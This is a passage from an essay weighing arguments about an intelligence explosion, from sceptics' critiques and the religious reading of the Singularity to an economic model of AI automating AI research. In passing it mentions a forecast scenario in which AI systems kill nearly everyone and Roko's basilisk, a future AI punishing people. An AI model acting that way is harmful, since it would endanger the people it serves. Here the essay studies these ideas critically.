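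Physical limits may also limit how large an intelligence explosion could get. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so chips cannot keep shrinking for long. Chalmers agreed that an explosion must stop somewhere. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, much less than a single AI chip, so today's machines are probably far from the most intelligence physics allows for a given amount of power.

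Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities that go into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. He invites believers to produce a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and writes that nobody has.

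Williams reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people, has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. A linear rise in chess rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning, because every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten. Thorstad can fairly answer that neither measure is intelligence, and that much of the improvement came from companies using exponentially more computing power. But whether progress looks linear or exponential depends a good deal on the scale used, which weakens arguments from growth rates on both sides.

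### Is intelligence one quantity?

Thorstad pointed out that Chalmers's example of Alan Turing confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, had made a similar distinction in "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016). He argued that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it, so a very intelligent machine might be no better than we are at raising its own intelligence.

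This was a good objection to the view that self-improvement would follow automatically from general intelligence. It has less force now that AI companies train their systems specifically to write software and do AI research. If the companies succeed, their systems will have the ability Walsh said they might lack.

Walsh also appealed to the mathematics of difficult problems. Suppose each extra item in a problem doubles the work of solving it exactly, as happens with some kinds of scheduling. A computer a thousand times as fast can then handle only about ten more items in the same time. If no better method exists, greater intelligence cannot get around this limit. But such limits apply only to exact solutions of the hardest cases. People who draw up timetables or design computer chips settle for good approximate answers, and a machine could do much better than they do without finding a perfect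 one.

Kevin Kelly complained in 2006 that the Singularity is "always near". In "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017), he argued that there are many kinds of thinking and that different minds are good at different ones. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it has buried thousands of acorns. He therefore rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and superintelligence at the top. He also saw no evidence that intelligence can increase without limit, since nothing else we know of in the physical world can.

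AI has turned out to be as uneven as Kelly expected. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics but cannot do his video editor's work. He also says it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. That is a problem for Kelly's conclusion, because separate abilities can still improve together. If a machine eventually surpasses people in every kind of thinking that matters for science, business and war, it makes little practical difference whether those are one ability or many.

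In "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment. A human brain in an octopus's body, he suggested, would probably cope badly. Even in a human body, a brain achieves little without the language, tools and knowledge of a civilisation, and people with exceptional IQs rarely achieve exceptional things. He concluded that improving the brain alone would soon stop helping, because the environment would limit what it could achieve.

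Chollet was arguing against the idea that a lone machine could rewrite itself into superintelligence. His argument applies less well to an AI company, whose systems are trained on much of what civilisation has written and use the same tools as the company's staff. If most human intelligence lies in civilisation rather than in individual brains, a very large population of artificial researchers with access to that civilisation might have much of that intelligence too.

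In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, after accounting for what it already knows and how much experience it has had. Thorstad mentions this measure as one option for making the explosion claim precise. On this definition one system can be more generally intelligent than another, but both still need experience to learn from. The definition therefore keeps the most durable part of Chollet's 2017 argument, that intelligence depends on experience.

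### Friction inside an AI company

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, expects AI to become central to AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in March 2026, he argues that an explosion requires a loop that runs without people, brings bigger gains each time and loses no efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three, so that in retrospect progress will look more linear than exponential.

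Some of the friction arises because lowering a model's error on a test set doesn't always make the model more useful to people. AI agents can already run experiments that lower the error, but the best researchers have to balance many goals at once. Lambert recalls the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a set of methods for automating the design of AI systems, but it never changed his job.

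Patel answers that AI research has good measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He responds to the objection that someone still has to supply the right data by citing a study he commissioned of models and public datasets from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and machine-written text. AI researchers can do that work without being experts in other fields, so AI might be able to do it too.

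His evidence comes from a period when human writing was still good enough to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which sides with Patel, accepts that filtering cannot raise data above the level of the best human work. To go beyond that level, AI has to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate.

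Lambert also doubts that large numbers of agents will help much. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could usefully direct thirty or forty, and copies of the same model tend to suggest the same things. He wrote that it would be nearly impossible to focus 10,000 artificial workers on one problem. Later that year OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so he was wrong at least about mathematics. But a proof has a single, precise goal, and his doubt may still hold for research without one.

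By October, Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thought models would be superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. He still did not expect easier experiments to make the models "dramatically different in nature". *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the objection that capable systems might discover an entirely new approach. It expects such a discovery in the coming decade, but at first through people and AI agents working together.

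In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) questions the "self" in self-improvement, arguing that a model improves only through a larger system of tests, graders and training data. He argues that each automatic loop is only as good as the signal that replaces human judgement. He expects a loop without fresh variety to feed back on itself, like a microphone too close to its loudspeaker.

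He cites an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build and run experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning an approach that had failed. This is direct evidence against the view that AI can already run a research programme, but weaker evidence about future models. Narayanan, whose own team found similar weaknesses, leaves them out of his argument because developers may overcome them soon. Salvaggio's question about the signal will remain relevant however good the models become.

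### Why a working loop might change the world slowly

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of the second claim in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. The paper separates inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

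In a later note, Narayanan applies this to AI companies. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects the same in research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas, so each will produce more while science as a whole advances no faster.

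The weak productivity figures so far fit this account. But the analogy with electricity assumes that people will still have to reorganise work around the new technology. An electric motor could not reorganise a factory, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might plan the reorganisation or run a new firm that didn't need reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on today's models than on how long human organisations remain necessary.

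### Skill without practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) connects slow adoption to the self-improvement loop. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that a data centre offers little practice at most jobs. The internet contains a vast amount of code, but its material on negotiating or running a company is mostly descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

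Reed thinks simulations would not fill the gap, because a simulator cannot contain information that nobody has yet. Customers reveal what they want only when someone offers them something. An isolated AI would therefore get better at its own tests without getting better at the real job. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. He thinks superintelligence is possible but expects it to require years of AI use throughout the economy.

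Forethought answers that trained models and learning methods generalise very differently. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both games. Human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers but also works for string theory. Automated researchers could therefore develop a better learning method in a data centre, test it on very different digital tasks, and then use it to learn real jobs from little data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of recorded work to learn from for every job.

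Those 300 years of recordings would still follow the consequences of any decision for at most four months. They could show an AI how managers make decisions, but not whether a strategy worked two years later. They would also show the results of other people's choices, and Reed argued that a learner needs to see the results of its own. So Forethought has a good answer for work with quick feedback, such as bookkeeping, but a weaker one for drug development or running a company.

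Firms may also refuse to hand over data that gives them an advantage. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices or exclusive deals for it, and thinks competition will make it hard for firms to keep refusing. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. That guess depends on the explosion coming first, and Forethought accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

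In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern how far AI is automating AI research, whereas many sceptics doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to a system that excels at everything. The findings therefore give those sceptics no reason to change their minds.

### How far scepticism goes

Williams thinks that none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, and that sceptics must therefore allow for being wrong when they consider what society should do. He thinks the best arguments concern speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and its effects more gradual than believers expect, but they do not show that AI will lead to a different outcome in the end.

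The economics writer Noah Smith is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that this is the right question for discussions of AI safety. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he predicted that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" either way. The speed still matters, because voters would have several chances to respond to a change spread over fifteen years but might have none if it took only one.

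## Forecast or prophecy: the religious reading of the Singularity

Sceptics such as Thorstad and Narayanan question whether the Singularity will happen, while other critics try to explain why so many people expect it. These critics argue that the belief has the form of a religious prophecy. Scholars of religion trace it to Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. Some philosophers say believers have too little evidence and are relying on faith. Political critics add that the belief is useful to companies that need to raise money. Any one of these criticisms could be right even if the others are wrong.

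### The rapture of the nerds

Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, in which Christ takes believers bodily up to heaven. The joke that computer enthusiasts have a Rapture of their own goes back at least to *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. Shalizi gives the phrase as "the Rapture for nerds" in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a review of the novel. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross titled their 2012 comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, which is now the familiar wording.

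Enthusiasts made the joke too. The technology magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians, a mainly Californian group of technological optimists, spoke jokingly of "the technorapture". People who quote MacLeod against the Singularity tend to forget that in his story the nerds are right and the Rapture happens.

Doctorow wrote in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, that he could not tell whether the Singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one.

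### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, worked out the comparison in detail. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope that people will receive purified bodies for living there. He found the same elements in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci extended the argument in a 2010 book with the same main title, and in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) he traced these ideas in films, magazines and government reports.

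The table sets out his comparison, with Good's argument for an intelligence explosion added in the last column.

| Feature | Jewish and Christian apocalyptic | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed present | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make us slow to learn, quick to forget, and mortal | Not needed |
| Imminent break | God will soon defeat evil | Machines will soon and very rapidly surpass us | Follows the first ultraintelligent machine, whenever that comes |
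| Purified bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds copied into robots, then living as software | None |
| Transformed world | A new kingdom without evil | A universe turned into a thinking computer | Machines far more intelligent than people, for good or ill |
| The dead | God raises them | Future minds simulate them | No claim |
| Certainty | God's plan settles the outcome | Evolution makes the outcome inevitable | "Unquestionably", once the first machine exists |

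Geraci's comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil closely, and the fit is hard to attribute to chance. Geraci noted some exceptions among similar writers, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. The comparison is a poor match for Good and a worse one for Chan and colleagues, whose case consists of an equation for research output and estimates of its terms. We can learn a lot from Geraci's comparison about the hope of uploading minds, but much less about whether AI research will accelerate.

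Geraci also argued that Western writers imagine AI in this way because they grew up in a culture full of apocalyptic religion. His best evidence is the contrast with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Japanese robotics has flourished without the Western story of escape from the body. The contrast suggests that religion affects the stories people tell about machines, although two cultures are a small sample and the comparison has no bearing on what the machines will be able to do.

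Geraci thought the ideas mattered "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence which research the public is willing to fund. In their introduction to a 2019 symposium, Geraci and Robinson wrote that engineers who promise immortal minds in machines "have engaged in religious work". In the same symposium, Ali objected in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* that Geraci's account leaves out race, which Ali considers inseparable from religion in this context.

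Geraci worked mostly from books, but the anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork, both online and in person, for her article in that symposium, "Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism". She studied transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and groups preoccupied with superintelligence, and found dread as well as hope.

Singler has also written about "Roko's basilisk", the idea that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. A contributor posted the idea in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum founded by Yudkowsky. It distressed some readers, and Yudkowsky banned discussion of it for years. The idea has obvious parallels with hell and with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. But few people on the forum accepted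 it, so it is better evidence of some members' fears than of the group's beliefs.

### Millennial hopes since 1626

Millennialism is the expectation that a perfected world is about to begin. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, thinks Enlightenment writers adopted this hope but expected science to fulfil it. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) begins with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, published in 1626, which imagines scientists who try to cure disease, slow ageing, restore youth and make new species. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet, Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin proposed that reason would eventually conquer death. Denis Diderot suggested in 1769 that sophisticated machines might have minds.

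This ancestry is well documented, but it does little to predict which of the hopes would be fulfilled. Physicians can now prevent or cure many of the diseases Bacon knew, and biologists routinely move genes from one species to another. Nobody has restored an old person's youth. All these hopes appear in the same book and share a religious background, which therefore cannot explain why some were fulfilled and others have not been.

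More damagingly, Hughes found that most believers in the Singularity thought technology would develop whatever people did, which is how religious millennialists usually think about history. Kurzweil, for example, pointed out that his trends had continued through wars and depressions. Moravec also had a counterpart to damnation. He wrote that beings who fail to keep up with their neighbours are likely to be "eaten", and that this might be the routine fate of people who stay on Earth too long.

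### The charge of fideism

A belief can resemble a religion and still have good evidence behind it, so some philosophers have examined the evidence for the Singularity. The most direct attack, "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic" by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays on both sides edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The paper defines the Singularity as the arrival, within a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people. It describes belief in this event as fideistic, meaning that it relies on faith where others would ask for reasons.

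Their argument runs as follows:

1. Belief in a momentous event that is unseen and far off in time, such as the Resurrection, must rest on reasoning, observation or faith.
2. Nobody has observed a superintelligent machine.
3. Reasoning can support the belief only through a valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. The main argument available is the one from AI to AI+ to AI++, which Chalmers built on Good's idea. It is valid, but its premises are not all probable.
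4. People who believe in the Singularity are therefore relying on faith.

They added that this does not make the belief false.

The argument depends on its third step, for which Bringsjord and his co-authors gave three reasons. First, human minds might compute things that no ordinary computer can. Mathematicians have described machines that do this without contradiction, and if people were such machines, AI might never reach our level. Second, AI had a poor record. Its roots go back to Aristotle's logic, yet in 2012 no computer could turn a mathematical description of a function into a working program as well as a mediocre novice could. Third, believers never explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence, so they could not know that machines would probably get from one to the other.

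The first reason shows only that the premise is uncertain. Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI who replied to the chapter, said that decades of cognitive science favour the view that the brain is an ordinary, if massively parallel, computer. The possibility that it is not has too little evidence behind it to make human-level AI improbable.

The second reason no longer holds now that AI programming is widespread. Even at the time, Vernor Vinge, who also replied, thought the task sounded feasible for the computers of 2012.

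The third reason sets too high a standard. We can tell from results that one chess player is stronger than another without knowing what the stronger player does differently. Vinge also proposed that a machine would reach what he called weak superhumanity if it passed a long, searching version of Turing's test, which requires it to converse as well as a person does, and then ran much faster. Bringsjord and colleagues rejected speed as a criterion. They expected machines that could coordinate every vehicle on the planet, but dismissed them in advance as "just fast processors". If they describe every success this way, no machine could ever count as evidence against their view.

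The argument also treats belief as all or nothing, although people can give the Singularity a probability. Suppose someone gives each of Chalmers's three premises a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. Each premise is probable, but the conclusion has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, each premise would need a probability of about 80 per cent. The test in step 3 is therefore too lenient towards someone who is sure of the conclusion, and it doesn't apply to someone who gives the conclusion a one-in-five chance and wants governments to prepare.

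The charge does not apply to Chalmers, for different reasons. His premises allow centuries for AI to arrive, which Bringsjord and his co-authors conceded was too long for their definition. In his reply to the 2012 symposium, Chalmers said his article argued that we should take the possibility of a singularity seriously, which does not require faith that one is coming.

The label "fideist" also doesn't fit the word's usual meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alvin Plantinga's description of a fideist as someone who urges reliance on faith rather than reason, and who may go on to disparage reason. Believers in the Singularity are much more likely to overrate reason. If their arguments are bad, they have made ordinary mistakes in reasoning. But the chapter does have a point against anyone who is certain of the last step, from AI+ to AI++, since even Chalmers had no conclusive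 argument that AI++ is possible.

### Eternal life as software

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, wrote the chapter before it in the same collection, "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" She invented the term "techno-supernaturalism" for the promise that people will live for ever as computer files. Kurzweil had written that the Singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly. Proudfoot compared this with a prayer in which St Anselm says that the light God dwells in is too bright for the eye of the soul.

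Most of her argument is about whether an uploaded person would survive. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern of information, so anything with the same pattern is the same person. Suppose that after Anna dies, a company runs two copies of her brain pattern, one online and one in a robot on a distant planet. If each copy is Anna, they must be the same person, yet they are in different places and having different experiences. If neither is Anna, she is dead. Moravec replied that both are versions of her, but that does not clearly show that Anna herself survives.

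Changes to the pattern create a similar difficulty. If a person is exactly one pattern, any upgrade ends that person's life. Frank Tipler, a physicist who defends resurrection by computer, therefore requires only that the earlier and later patterns be "sufficiently close". But small changes can add up, so that each version is the same person as the one before while the last is a different person from the first. Proudfoot considered using fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, to remove this contradiction.

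Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher on complex systems, replied that this was "analytic nitpicking", because personal identity is vague in ordinary life too. He thought identity depended on continuity, so someone who replaced body parts with electronics one at a time might survive, but a simulation started decades after death would not be the same person. He agreed with Proudfoot about the religious parallel and found it obvious that the technological hope came directly from the older religious one.

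Proudfoot's argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to live for ever by uploading, but an intelligence explosion could happen even if every upload were only a copy.

### Ideology and money

The political critics say that belief in the Singularity serves the people who promote it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe, effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI grew out of these movements and has roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They also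 say that companies talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability for the harm their systems do.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, makes the financial point more bluntly. It says that chief executives promise utopia "any day now" for the "measly price" of seven trillion dollars, a sum it attributes to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Gebru and Torres would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, and to stop trying to build a machine that is supposed to know everything.

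Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that technology billionaires believe in a kind of salvation through technology. This belief reduces complicated social problems to engineering, offers the hope of escaping death, and makes the growth of their own companies look like a moral duty, in his account. Will Douglas Heaven compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2025. He argued that in both cases, believers think they have seen a truth that others miss, and the idea is flexible enough to survive after a predicted date passes.

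Critics of the TESCREAL label say it lumps together people who disagree. The writer Ozy Brennan argued in 2024 that the seven movements are far from a single ideology, and that Torres had mistaken philosophical thought experiments for plans. Hughes has also attacked the label, and his earlier research gives some support to the view that it groups people who disagree. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association between 2003 and 2007, he found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. Only a minority of transhumanists expected a Singularity by 2050. In 2009, libertarians and Singularity believers campaigned to push the left off the association's board.

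Some of the founders of transhumanism did have links to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist. But Hughes reports that almost all transhumanists today oppose any state control of reproduction. As with Bacon's wish list, where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true.

The charge of commercial interest deserves more weight when the only evidence is a company's word. If a firm that needs investors would say that AGI is near whether or not it believed this, its statement is not evidence that AGI is near. Anthropic, for example, reported in a filing for its share sale that it had met its own threshold for accelerating research. Outside tests of what the systems can do are better evidence because an executive's motives do not affect the scores. Commercial interest also cannot explain much of the idea's history. Von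 Neumann, Good and Vinge had no AI company to finance, and Yudkowsky has spent years urging companies to stop.

### How believers reply

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered the charge that his ideas were religious. He acknowledged that his expectations resembled those of traditional religions, but said he had not been looking for a substitute faith. He had begun studying technological trends to work out when the parts for his inventions would be ready. Being a Singularitarian, he wrote, is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". The Guardian's *God in the Machine* reports that many transhumanists similarly see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment.

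Kurzweil's account of his motives may well be accurate, but his better defence is that anyone can check his figures for the price of computing. That defence covers only part of the book, because the figures don't support his prediction that the universe will "wake up". Geraci also points out that Kurzweil himself wrote of the need for a new religion.

Yudkowsky objected to this style of criticism. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan, who had called the Singularity an escapist fantasy, asked him why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts about the world by psychoanalysing people. He is right that people's motives for believing in the Singularity don't determine whether it will happen. But if people want it to be true because they are afraid of death, we should discount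 their confidence and check their arguments more carefully.

Believers also list differences between the Singularity and the Rapture. Hughes quotes a list from Wikipedia: people would cause the Singularity, its outcome is uncertain, and it involves no privilege for insiders or revenge on unbelievers. The list fits some believers better than others. Moravec thought the outcome was inevitable and expected latecomers to be eaten. Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* fits the list better, because in one of its endings the machines kill nearly everyone, including the people who built them.

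Forecasts and prophecies can both predict catastrophe, and the Book of Revelation is full of it. The main difference is that in Revelation the righteous are safe. Good himself came to doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would save humanity. His 1965 paper opened by saying that human survival depended on building one soon, but in 1998 he wrote that "survival" should perhaps be "extinction".

Some believers are comfortable with the religious reading. Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agreed that the Singularity is not in itself a religion but considered it compatible with religious views. The Mormon Transhumanist Association treats the Singularity as a parallel to the Millennium of Mormon prophecy and argues that people may have to carry out the resurrection themselves.

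### What separates a forecast from a prophecy

Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues that people who ask whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate mistake "the nature of prophecy", since a prophecy reveals what its author thinks of human beings. That may be a good way to read science fiction, but Kurzweil offered his dates as predictions, and governments and investors need to know whether such predictions are accurate.

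A useful forecast has a date, a mechanism, a stated probability and conditions that would prove it wrong, and its author revises it after an error. The table applies these criteria to four predictions. The first is from the Millerites, an American religious movement of the 1840s that, as Hughes notes, gave rise to the Seventh-day Adventists.

| Prediction | Date | Mechanism | Probability | What would count as failure | Response to error or new evidence |
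|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Millerites: Christ will return | 22 October 1844 | God's plan, as the Bible reveals it | None, since they were certain | The day passes without his return | Many left; others said the event had happened in heaven |
| Moravec: machines will simulate the dead back to life | None | Vast computing power applied to traces of the past | None | Nothing stated | None possible yet |
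| Kurzweil: human intelligence will grow a billionfold | 2045 | Exponential growth in computing | None | Unclear, because nobody can measure the increase | Kept the date in 2024 |
| Kokotajlo: an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | AI takes over AI research | Over 50 per cent | No such AI by then | Has revised his dates in public |

The Millerites show that setting a date is not enough to keep a prediction testable. Their prediction gave an exact date and failed visibly, but some of them then claimed that the event had happened where nobody could check. *Heaven* raises the concern that believers in AGI could do the same by redefining the term whenever a date passes. The remedy is to specify beforehand what a machine must be able to do to count as AGI.

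A forecast that specifies a mechanism can be tested before its predicted date. If automated research is going to cause an intelligence explosion, AI should first take over a growing share of the work at AI companies, and progress there should speed up. If neither happens, a forecaster can lower the probability without waiting for 2029. Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is much easier to test than his prediction for 2045, because it concerns tasks that people can give a machine.

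It takes many forecasts to show how accurate someone's probabilities are. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20 per cent chance, about ten should happen. One event can't show whether the forecaster was well calibrated, and a Singularity would happen at most once. The best available substitute is to judge the same person's forecasts of smaller steps, such as AI's test scores and the share of research it does.

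These standards apply equally to people who predict that no Singularity will come. Bringsjord and his co-authors set a fair test by naming a task that computers could not do, but they did not say what they would conclude if computers learned to do it. Erdil's predictions for 2027 about video games and laundry-folding robots are better in this respect, because anyone can check them by the end of that year.

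## Whether AI research by AI compounds or runs down

Most forecasters who predict an intelligence explosion now expect it to happen through AI taking over AI research. Progress would then speed up only if better software added artificial researchers faster than new ideas became harder to find. Economists and forecasters have been trying to measure both rates.

They mostly study a software intelligence explosion, holding the stock of chips fixed. Nobody expects AI companies to stop buying chips, but a feedback loop that did not have to wait for new factories could run very fast.

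### The condition for acceleration

Most of the models use the same equation as Chan and colleagues, which adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With R for research effort and c for a constant, it is:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × R^λ

As before, A is the efficiency of the software, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists usually assume that λ is no higher than 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

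growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

If research effort stays the same, growth slows as the software improves. Companies normally avoid this by hiring more researchers and buying more computers.

Once AI does all the research, research input (R) rises in proportion to the level of software (A), so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as the software improves if r, which equals λ/β, is above 1.

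For example, suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months. If λ is 0.8, each takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before. After 46 months the software has doubled only five times, and the tenth doubling takes 21 months.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how abruptly. Chan and colleagues used a λ of 1.40, which is surprisingly high because it means that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of progress. Halving both λ and β leaves r at about 1.4 and brings λ below 1, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17.

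Automation would still matter if r were below 1, because progress would jump when artificial researchers took over. The value of r only determines whether progress would then accelerate from that new pace or gradually slow down.

### Estimating r from past research

If software has been improving at a steady rate, R^λ and A^β must have been growing equally fast. So r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, or the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

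For computer chips, this formula gives an r of about 5. Thorstad cited an eighteenfold rise in research effort from 1971 to 2014, which is about four doublings, and chips doubled about 21 times in those years. Ideas were getting harder to find, but slowly enough that chips would have passed the test easily if they could have designed and built their own successors.

Software is harder to assess, because researchers have no agreed measure of its quality and few records of the effort behind it. Erdil and colleagues surveyed estimation methods for Epoch AI in 2024 and applied some of them to software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this work and Forethought's 2025 analysis both imply that software progress would slow if research effort stopped growing. The dispute is about whether AI systems could add enough research effort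 to prevent that slowdown.

Forethought thought AI research by AI probably could compound. It estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, a compromise between two imperfect figures. Training efficiency for language models had doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but this figure left out later refinements such as fine-tuning and better prompts. The cost of running models of a given quality had halved in less than four months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought used the number of researchers to measure effort and concluded that software had probably grown faster than effort, which puts r above 1.

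The figures behind the compromise vary widely. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every 25 days in the video game Dota. Across algorithms of all kinds, nearly half of the families had barely improved in decades on very large problems. If AI research moved to a different kind of algorithm, the pace of the past decade might be a poor guide to future progress.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, showed that estimates of r depend heavily on the choice of data. They first measured research effort by counting published papers. This gave central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. For language models, the whole 90 per cent range was above 1.

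They then measured research effort differently, using OpenAI's staff and computing power after the launch of ChatGPT. Each year, the company's spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort, roughly its share of the cost, r comes to about 0.96.

Neither measure of research effort is good. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision research that contributed a lot to one of the transformer's techniques. Counting OpenAI's own staff and computers misses academic research that the company benefits from. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the companies, so including it would raise r. Both calculations also assume that software has improved at a constant rate, but models trained to reason at length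 may have sped up that improvement.

Estimates of software progress differ even more than estimates of effort. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a leading model. If research effort has tripled every year, the lowest figure gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest about 2.1. An r of 0.4 would rule out a software intelligence explosion, while an r of 2.1 would make one likely unless something else prevented it.

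Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 suggest that some of the lower figures are too low. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

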